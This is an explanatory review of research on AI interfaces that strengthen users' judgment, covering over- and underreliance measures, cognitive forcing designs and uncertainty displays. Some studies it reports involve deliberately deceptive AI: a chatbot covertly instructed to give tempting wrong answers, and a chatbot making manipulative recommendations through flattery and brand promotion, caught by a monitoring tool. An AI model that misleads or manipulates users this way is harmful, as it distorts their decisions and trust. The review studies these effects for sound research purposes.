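# AI interfaces designed to strengthen users' judgment: how they work and whether they favor augmenting tools over autonomous AI

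## The problem of accepting wrong AI answers, and how it is measured

An AI interface is the screen and sequence of steps through which a person receives an AI system's output. Most interfaces to large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) give the user a finished answer with an explanation. Some designers instead try to improve the user's judgment. They build interfaces that have the user commit to an answer first, mark where the AI is unsure, present opposing arguments, or withhold the answer and ask questions. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers test these designs in experiments, and much of this work is motivated by their worry that people accept many wrong AI answers.

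Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared two ways of presenting the same AI advice. They showed people photographs of a glass jar of chickpeas and asked how many it held (the answer was 403). Each person guessed, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and guessed again. Some people saw the whole calculation, ending in a recommended number. For others the researchers deleted the last step, so anyone who wanted the AI's number had to work it out. The researchers chose advice that was about right for some people and much too high or too low for others. Across this jar and a second one of jellybeans, people shown the incomplete calculation relied on their own estimate more often when the advice was bad. They also took longer and, by the study's most sensitive measure, passed up more of the good advice.

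### Two errors that pull against each other

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, treat it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A user who accepts every answer from a highly accurate AI will usually be correct without showing this ability.

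Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The user rejects 5 of the 70 right answers, an underreliance rate of about 7%, and accepts 24 of the 30 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 80%.

Suppose a designer adds a stern warning, and the user responds by rejecting a quarter of the answers they would have accepted, without knowing which are wrong. The user now accepts about 49 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Overreliance falls to 60%, but underreliance rises to 30%, and the user makes 39 mistaken decisions instead of 29. A researcher who measured only overreliance would report a success. A design that helped the user spot half of the wrong answers they had been accepting, and changed nothing else, would cut the mistakes from 29 to 17.

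| Interface | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Mistaken decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 24 | 7% | 80% | 29 |
| Lowers trust across the board | 49 | 18 | 30% | 60% | 39 |
| Helps the user tell right from wrong | 65 | 12 | 7% | 40% | 17 |

Doubting AI answers indiscriminately does more harm as the AI improves, because more of the answers users reject are right. It would help only if most of the answers users were accepting were wrong.

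Bo and colleagues built a score to detect this. They divide the rate at which people accept good advice by the rate at which they accept bad advice, so a score of 1 means the user follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. The invented user scores about 1.2 with the original interface, still about 1.2 after the warning, and 2.3 with the interface that helps them tell good advice from bad. When the researchers used the score to test three real designs with 400 people, the designs tended to reduce reliance of every kind. Only a plain reminder to verify the answer significantly improved the score, and it did so on logic questions from the US law school admission test but not on the jars.

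### The standard experiment

To score a decision as overreliance, a researcher has to know that the AI was wrong. Some researchers run a real model on questions with known answers and record its errors. Others plant the errors. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI altogether. Participants then make decisions, and the researcher checks each one against the correct answer.

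In 20 of the 22, participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then could revise. Researchers need the initial answer because, if a user already agreed with the AI, a matching final answer doesn't show whether the user relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that the person's own prediction lets a researcher calculate how well the best possible combination of human and AI information would have done, and compare the real performance with that benchmark.

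Recording the first answer also makes possible two measures that count only disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets them out as fractions, which in words come to this:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

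Both should be high. Simpler measures, such as how often the final answer matches the AI's, don't account for who was right. Even a combined score can mislead, because it can rise when people are no better at catching the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

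The two-step procedure changes the behavior it is meant to measure. Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is itself a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. Bo and colleagues chose the procedure deliberately, because paid online participants have little stake in the questions and showing them the AI's answer from the start might artificially inflate overreliance. That argument is fair for a student who has already tried the problem, but weaker for a search engine that puts an AI summary above the results, where two-step experiments probably understate overreliance. The choice of participants is another limit, since 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

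### What happens when the AI is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult the AI whenever they liked. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants worked through seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. Participants with AI access had a GPT-4o chatbot next to the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases.

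In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is 25 points above the baseline and about 14 points below it (the paper's abstract gives the drop as 15). These figures include the nearly half of trials in which people never opened the chatbot. When people did consult it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time, almost the same rates as the invented user in the table.

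Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. Across both kinds of trial, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, some five points more than people without it. That would have looked like a modest benefit, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. Chatbot users' confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and it did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

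The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered everyone's accuracy. Under the limit, people who frequently used the chatbot still did far better when it was right (71.3% of puzzles solved) than when it was wrong (12.1%).

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered half of the participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. The other half got neither the incentives nor the feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the combination raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of right advice they accepted from 87.6% to 92.2%. Because both kinds of error fell, people were relying on the chatbot more appropriately, not just trusting it less. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of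 the feedback, since the same people received both.

The same data can also be read less favorably. Each participant solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% in the paid group and 30.7% in the unpaid group. Compared with working alone, that is about 19 points lower for paid participants and 12 points lower for unpaid ones. The comparison rests on a single puzzle per person, and the exact gap is uncertain. Nave said in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system should help people when it is right and do them no harm when it is wrong. Even with pay and feedback, people did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none.

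These conditions were artificial because the chatbot erred far more often than a current model would on easy puzzles, its errors were ones people find tempting, and nobody used it for more than one session. An assistant that is seldom wrong would mislead people less often, but it would presumably also give them less reason to stay alert.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer, an option that most reliance experiments leave out. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and picked questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6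 on a 100-point scale without the AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of right answers dropped from 28% to 10%.

This study also varied pay, but without the feedback that Shaw and Nave had combined with it. In Experiment 3, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. With money at stake, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got 16% right, up from 11%. People without the AI got about 28% right. However, the AI was nearly always wrong, so a user who rejected all its answers would have appeared to judge them almost perfectly. The design therefore cannot distinguish better judgment from general suspicion of the AI.

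### Habit or choice

Researchers explain overreliance in two main ways, and the explanations recommend different designs.

On the first account, overreliance is a habit. The user accepts a fluent, confident answer before thinking about it deliberately. Psychologists have long described automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's output, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional. Shaw and Nave, who lean toward this account, call the behavior "cognitive surrender" and argue that a confident answer from outside weakens the signals of doubt that would normally prompt careful thought. If they are right, a design has to interrupt users before they accept an answer, because an explanation that is easy to check will not do much for someone who never starts checking.

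The other account treats overreliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is the main source for this view. Raees and Papangelis illustrate it by noting that a person has good reason to check an AI-drafted email to the boss, but little reason to check whether an AI has judged the mood of a tweet correctly. On this view, the design has to make checking easier or mistakes more consequential, so a forced pause that leaves checking as laborious as before should achieve little.

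The results so far do not settle which account is right. People rejected twice as many wrong answers when they received money and feedback, which fits the choice account because the reward for checking had gone up. But being told "incorrect" after an answer could also have broken a habit or taught people that this chatbot makes mistakes. Pay without feedback moved people slightly in the direction the choice account predicts, though ten cents is a small incentive. A time limit makes it harder to reflect and to check, so both accounts predict that people would accept more wrong advice under one. Instead, they followed it 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. Shaw and Nave counted late answers as errors, which may have masked part of the effect.

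Some people may accept wrong answers because they can't recognize them, rather than out of habit or choice. People working alone solved fewer than half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so many who accepted a wrong answer might not have recognized it however hard they looked. People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through new problems, followed faulty advice less often. A pause or a bonus doesn't give users the knowledge to spot an error, so a design would have to give users who lack it evidence they can assess.

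### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Many researchers ask users how far they trust the AI, which is much easier than observing whether they rely on it but measures an attitude rather than an action. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people took advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

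Users' attitudes toward an AI only partly predict their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. A design that got users to look at the evidence might therefore score worse on such ratings even if it worked as intended.

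A closer correlation would not solve the problem, because people who follow advice more often may also follow more wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Confidence is no more reliable as a measure. Bo and colleagues asked people how confident they were before and after reading the advice, and in some conditions confidence rose more among those who had wrongly followed or rejected it.

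## Making users think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing began in medicine. Doctors often reach a wrong diagnosis despite knowing enough to reach the right one, because they settle on an early impression before putting the evidence together. Some medical educators taught doctors about such biases in courses and simulations, hoping they would remember the lesson later. Others interrupted the decision itself by requiring doctors to work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" before committing, or explicitly rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought the idea to AI interfaces, citing studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

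The medical version relies on the doctor knowing enough to spot the mistake. AI users are less likely to have that knowledge, because people often turn to AI for things they don't know.

### Ways of interrupting a user

In the most familiar design, the user answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and can then revise. Someone who already has an answer is less likely to anchor on the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to ask why. Most reliance experiments already work this way.

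A designer can also make the user wait. The interface displays a message such as "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, although the answer is ready. While waiting, the user may look at the problem and form a guess, then check whether the AI's explanation supports it.

In an on-demand design, users see no advice until they click a button. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had requested, and they cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's own idea. But a button does little to slow down someone who clicks it straight away. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to choose to consult their chatbot, and when they did, they followed about four in five of its wrong answers. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) asked 810 people to sort statements about food into facts and myths, and let them choose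 whether to see ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. People used ChatGPT differently depending on how they usually make decisions, so the button probably interrupts some people much more than others.

A partial explanation gives the user the AI's suggestion and some of the reasoning, and the user has to work out the rest. In their task with a jar of chickpeas, Bo and colleagues also removed the final number.

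The newest variant is for long pieces of work, where there is no single answer to accept or reject. Many AI tools now list their planned steps before they produce a document. In this variant, the interface asks the user to pick one of those steps and name what the AI must have assumed in proposing it.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues compared deciding first, waiting and asking with two ordinary AI interfaces and with no AI. They recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of 199. They excluded most of the others for repeatedly picking ingredients that were not on the plate. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten.

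The AI was simulated. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals and the wrong one in the rest. One ordinary interface showed the AI's suggestion immediately and explained it with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each replacement. The other also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. Each participant answered two sets of 12 scored questions, using a different interface for each set, and the AI was wrong on three questions in each set.

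| | No AI | Ordinary AI interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing users to think before accepting the AI's answer cut overreliance on its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. But on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had no AI still found the right ingredient far more often than those who were forced to think.

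Total accuracy rose by only one point, although the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions and a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by almost five. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs did slightly worse, answering roughly 67% of questions correctly, compared with 72% for the other group. The researchers did not report that comparison and the gap may be chance, but it is what one would expect if forcing made people somewhat more suspicious of all suggestions, good or bad. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above either group's average.

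The experiment does not show which kind of interruption works best. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and only about 44 people used each interface, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues reported that the designs that reduced overreliance most received the least favorable ratings, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.91 for the ordinary interfaces and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), though no more difficult.

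The evidence for a conflict is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations don't show that forcing users to think made them like the system less, because someone who trusts an AI will accept more of its errors with any interface.

Outside an experiment, people may stop using a product that makes them think harder. Riva, a researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate friction when the stakes are high, but says that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. The participants in the 2021 experiment were paid to finish, so their ratings can't show how many people would stop using such a product.

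The researchers also tested whether forcing helps people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helps others. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questionnaire items and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people in the high group who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. In the low group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues warned that forcing might widen the gap between people who already think hard about such problems and those who don't.

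The difference is much smaller for the choice of ingredient alone, where the high group improved by 21 points and the low group by 17, both significant gains. The researchers tested the two groups separately, and a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the gains differ. The high group also had more room to improve. With the ordinary interfaces, they accepted 77% of the AI's wrong ingredients, compared with 50% for the low group, who made more mistakes of their own.

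People high in need for cognition gained most from the forcing designs, but they trusted and liked them less than the ordinary ones. Ratings from people low in need for cognition barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that designers might therefore use stricter interruptions for the low group, who might benefit from them and tolerate them, but did not test this.

### Questioning the AI's plan

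The three 2021 designs gave people a chance to think but no guidance on what to think about. None of them asked users why a suggestion might be wrong, though later papers sometimes describe the experiment that way. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that do give guidance, using plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written in advance.

Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of work: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a reorganized set of council minutes and a news summary. Each piece had a plan and a draft. Three of the plans had a planted flaw that carried through to the draft: one contained an unsuitable step, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready both were to use, completed whatever prompt their group received, rated them again, and wrote feedback.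 The researchers used the feedback to check whether each person had caught the flaw.

One group answered the assumptions prompt by choosing at least one step of the plan and saying what the AI had assumed, either in their own words or by picking from options GPT-4o had written. Another group answered a what-if prompt, which asked them to identify the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed."

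People who named assumptions overrelied least, and people who answered the what-if prompt overrelied most. These two groups differed significantly in both overreliance and accuracy. No other comparison of overreliance or accuracy was significant, including the one between the assumptions prompt and the "Proceed" button.

The abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. The raw results support choosing it over the what-if prompt for this kind of work, but they don't establish that it is better than no prompt. Part of the gap between the two prompts may be due to the what-if prompt making people's judgment worse. The statistically significant result is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated several judgments by the same person as independent.

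The researchers ran a second analysis to deal with that problem, adjusting for differences between people and between tasks. As printed, the adjusted accuracy figures are in the exact reverse of the raw order: 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if prompt. Yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent and interprets the 33% as a sign that the assumptions prompt reduced mistakes.

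The most likely explanation is that the codes for "accurate" and "inaccurate" were swapped in the model. If the 33% is the share of mistaken judgments, the groups fall into the same order as in the raw data. A swap would also explain why people appear more accurate on flawed work in the adjusted model but less accurate on it in the raw data. If the codes were swapped, the assumptions prompt might even work better than no prompt, but the paper's results on that comparison also conflict. One test shows a clear difference between the two groups (p = 0.002) and another shows none (p = 0.33). The model can't count as evidence for either side until it is corrected or explained.

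Users' helpfulness ratings for the what-if and assumptions prompts did not differ significantly, although Ghosh and colleagues report that users found the what-if prompt more helpful. The what-if prompt worked less well than the assumptions prompt. People rated the combination of both prompts most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt. Overall mental workload was similar in every group, so a short question about a plan may at least add little to users' workload.

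### When extra thinking adds little

A partial explanation might work better than a complete one if the gap makes people think. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

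Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. The simplest interpretation is that the information helped people, and withholding some of it made the explanations less helpful. Partial explanations could still be useful when full ones aren't available or when the aim is for the user to learn. People high in need for cognition again benefited more, this time from explanations.

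Bo and colleagues' three designs (the incomplete calculation, the reminder to verify, and highlighting of uncertain parts of the advice) reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. All participants, including those shown the advice in its ordinary form, answered alone before seeing it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding these designs when users had already answered for themselves, and the designs mostly made those users more cautious.

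Vejandla and colleagues (2026) had 373 people judge the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with the help of biased AI recommendations. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the experiment's three forcing designs reduced the influence of the AI's bias, and they were particularly ineffective among people low in need for cognition.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment on the same kind of decision, suggests why. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. If a biased AI recommends the police for a Black man, the recommendation may look reasonable for that call. The bias shows only when many calls are compared,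 so thinking harder about one call doesn't reveal it. But participants' decisions remained unbiased when the AI's advice described the case with a flag instead of recommending an action.

### What the user has to know

Forcing can help only if the user knows, or can find out, something that would expose the error. In the meal experiment, on the questions the AI got wrong, 49% of people without AI found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those using the ordinary interfaces and 27% of those using the forcing designs. Forcing thus recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to the wrong suggestions. If it had worked perfectly, it would have brought people back to about 49%, because the rest didn't know the answer.

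The second choice in that task, picking a replacement ingredient, was harder, and more thinking did not make up for the knowledge people lacked. They could see an overlooked ingredient in the photograph, but the researchers had ranked the replacements partly using a database of flavor molecules, which nobody could be expected to know. When the AI was wrong, 27% of the people using forcing designs found the right ingredient, but only 9% also found the best replacement.

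Someone who attended a meeting could probably catch a mistake in an AI summary of it if they stopped to think, but pausing wouldn't help them check a translation from a language they don't know unless the interface also gave them something to check it against. One of Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. A question in the prompt about what a particular step assumed led the interviewee to realize that the AI was relying on information that wasn't in the source material. Because the interviewee had the source at hand, the question was enough to help them turn a vague impression into a specific criticism.

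For deciding first to work, the user's mistakes also have to differ from the AI's. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that people find tempting even without AI. A person who chooses the tempting answer and then sees the AI give the same one has no disagreement to investigate, and may become more confident. Deciding first works better against AI errors that a person would not make alone, such as failing to see the bread on a plate.

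Even a user who could find the error may decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found, across five studies with 731 people, that overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake. A 30-second wait changes none of these factors, and a user who has already decided not to check the answer can spend the wait looking at something else.

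### Interrupting only some of the time

When the AI is usually right, constant interruption takes a lot of time for each error it prevents. Suppose a user waits 30 seconds before every answer, and the wait helps as much as the forcing designs did on average in the meal experiment. Over 100 questions, the user would wait 50 minutes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the waits would prevent about five errors, or one for about every ten minutes of waiting. If it is right 98% of the time, they would prevent fewer than one error in every 200 questions, and each would take more than two hours of waiting. These estimates leave out good advice that the user might come to doubt.

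Users may also stop paying attention. The review *Who Does What?* notes that forcing may have made automation bias worse in some studies. It points to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they begin to ignore them.

Buçinca and colleagues proposed reserving the strongest interruptions for the small fraction of cases in which they would probably improve the decision. The system would have to predict how well a given person would answer a given question with each kind of support. They suggested basing this prediction on the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition.

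Buçinca later worked on a way to learn such a policy, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good outcomes. In the offline version, the program learns from records of earlier sessions, so it doesn't have to experiment on new users. Here it learns which support to show and when, and the researchers consider users' need for cognition particularly relevant to that choice. The designer has to decide what counts as a good outcome. A program rewarded only for correct decisions could learn to steer users toward accepting a highly accurate AI's recommendations, while one rewarded for what users learn might withhold the answer.

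An interface could also interrupt users more often if their behavior suggests they rely too much on the AI, and leave others alone. Ghosh and colleagues cite Swaroop and colleagues (2025), who identified a group of "over-reliers" who put in less effort with AI support and felt they had less choice and control. But recognizing over-reliers requires some cases where the AI is known to be wrong, which are easy to set up in an experiment and much harder to find in ordinary use.

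Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a tool that uses a separate AI model to determine when to step in. The tool, an animated dog in the user's browser, monitors a chatbot conversation for manipulative tactics such as flattery or the promotion of a particular brand. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that made some manipulative recommendations. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of these recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When the same warning also required a written response, people followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two rates.

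The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it can't show that the written response did harm, but it gives no sign that writing helped. People also didn't become much better at recognizing manipulation, since 80% of them never flagged a manipulative message. These figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether the warning also made people less likely to accept good ones.

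People absorb an AI's writing suggestions gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to interrupt them. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers in real time how closely their text resembles the AI's but leaves them free to continue. Only four students tried it. It seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing, but nobody has shown that it helps writers reject bad suggestions. The main experiment, with 47 people, used suggestions that the researchers had checked were accurate, so it measured the AI's influence on writing, not overreliance.

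Selective friction requires a way to tell when the AI may be wrong. An interface that relies on the AI's own uncertainty won't interrupt users when the AI is confidently wrong, which is when they most need it. A second model can catch some of those errors, but it will miss others and raise false alarms. If a system has good evidence that an answer is wrong, it could correct the answer or show users the evidence, and it might not need to make them wait.

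## Showing how uncertain the AI is

An interface can show people how likely each answer is to be wrong and let them decide which ones to check, without interrupting them. The display might be a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure," shading over doubtful words, or a short list of possible answers. These displays can help only if they show more uncertainty when the AI is wrong, and if the user can do something useful about a doubtful answer.

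### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token it might write next. Developers can convert the probability of the token it chose into a measure of uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used this formula:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(log probability)

Software usually stores these probabilities as natural logarithms. The exponential function converts them back, and the uncertainty is one minus the probability. A token with a log probability of −0.105 had a probability of 90%, so its uncertainty is 10%. If a word consists of several tokens, the researchers average their log probabilities first. Three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90% give the word an uncertainty of 26%.

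Word probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which doesn't always match whether the answer is correct. A model might split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" although both are right, or give a high probability to every word of a common misconception. The problem is smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true."

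Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, either for the whole answer or for each step of its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this is more accurate than calculating confidence from token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite work in which stated confidence was less accurate. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found the reverse in a puzzle task where an AI had to pick the piece a person was describing. The token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but the AI picked the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was, its estimates were much closer to its real accuracy.

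A system can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are Canberra and three are Sydney, the model is less certain than if all ten are Canberra. The system has to group answers by meaning because the model can phrase the same answer in many ways. This method doesn't need access to token probabilities, but it takes extra computation, and a mistake the model makes every time will look like certainty.

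### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If an AI is calibrated, then 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure how far an AI falls short of this, researchers usually calculate its expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

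ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, with 95% confidence on 80 of them and 50% on the other 20. If it gets 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 right, its ECE is zero. If it gets only 60 of the 80 right, the gap in that bin is 20 percentage points and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.16. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44 for the token probabilities and 0.15 for the estimates they asked for.

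An AI can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures don't help users find its errors. If an AI answered 86 of 100 questions correctly and always gave its confidence as 86%, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell from the figures which 14 answers were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the AI that always gives 86% scores 0.5, and the calibrated AI in the previous example scores about 0.80.

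### Why a calibrated number may not improve decisions

That calibrated AI gets 86 of the 100 questions right without help. Suppose a user sees its confidence, accepts the 80 high-confidence answers, and decides the other 20 alone.

| Who decides the 20 doubtful cases | Right among the 80 | Right among the 20 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| A user who is right 60% of the time | 76 | 12 | 88 |
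| A user who is right 45% of the time | 76 | 9 | 85 |

Both users respond sensibly to the same accurate display, but one improves on the AI's result and the other worsens it. To improve on it, a user has to be right more than half the time on the questions the AI finds hard. People who do well on most questions may still fall short, because what is hard for the AI is often hard for them too.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw the AI's confidence score, worded as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one." The researchers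 had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every level. But the scores did not make people's final predictions more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI did better at every level of confidence, including the lowest, so there was no level at which participants should have relied on their own predictions instead.

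The researchers also told some participants that they could see a fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status. This did not change how often they followed the AI. But the extra fact was of little use, since the AI was almost as accurate without it (83%) as with it (84%). With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A single figure for the AI's overall accuracy is even less useful for judging a particular answer, because it is the same for every answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI performed as described, they would have done far better by accepting all its answers. Participants who were more confident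 in their first answer were less likely to switch. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of AI answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence the AI stated.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead an expert. Suppose an AI estimates a 20% chance of melanoma from a photograph of a mole, and 20% of patients with similar photographs do have it. The doctor also knows that this patient's mole has changed recently. Among patients with similar photographs and a recent change, the rate might be 50%. The AI's estimate would then be right on average but much too low for this patient, and the doctor couldn't tell from it how far to adjust.

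Following the AI is usually the most accurate policy unless the user knows something the AI doesn't, in which case they need an uncertainty estimate that takes that knowledge into account. Hullman and colleagues suggest calibrating predictions against the person's own judgment as well as the AI's. That requires a record of people's judgments, which an interface could collect by making users answer before seeing the AI's answer.

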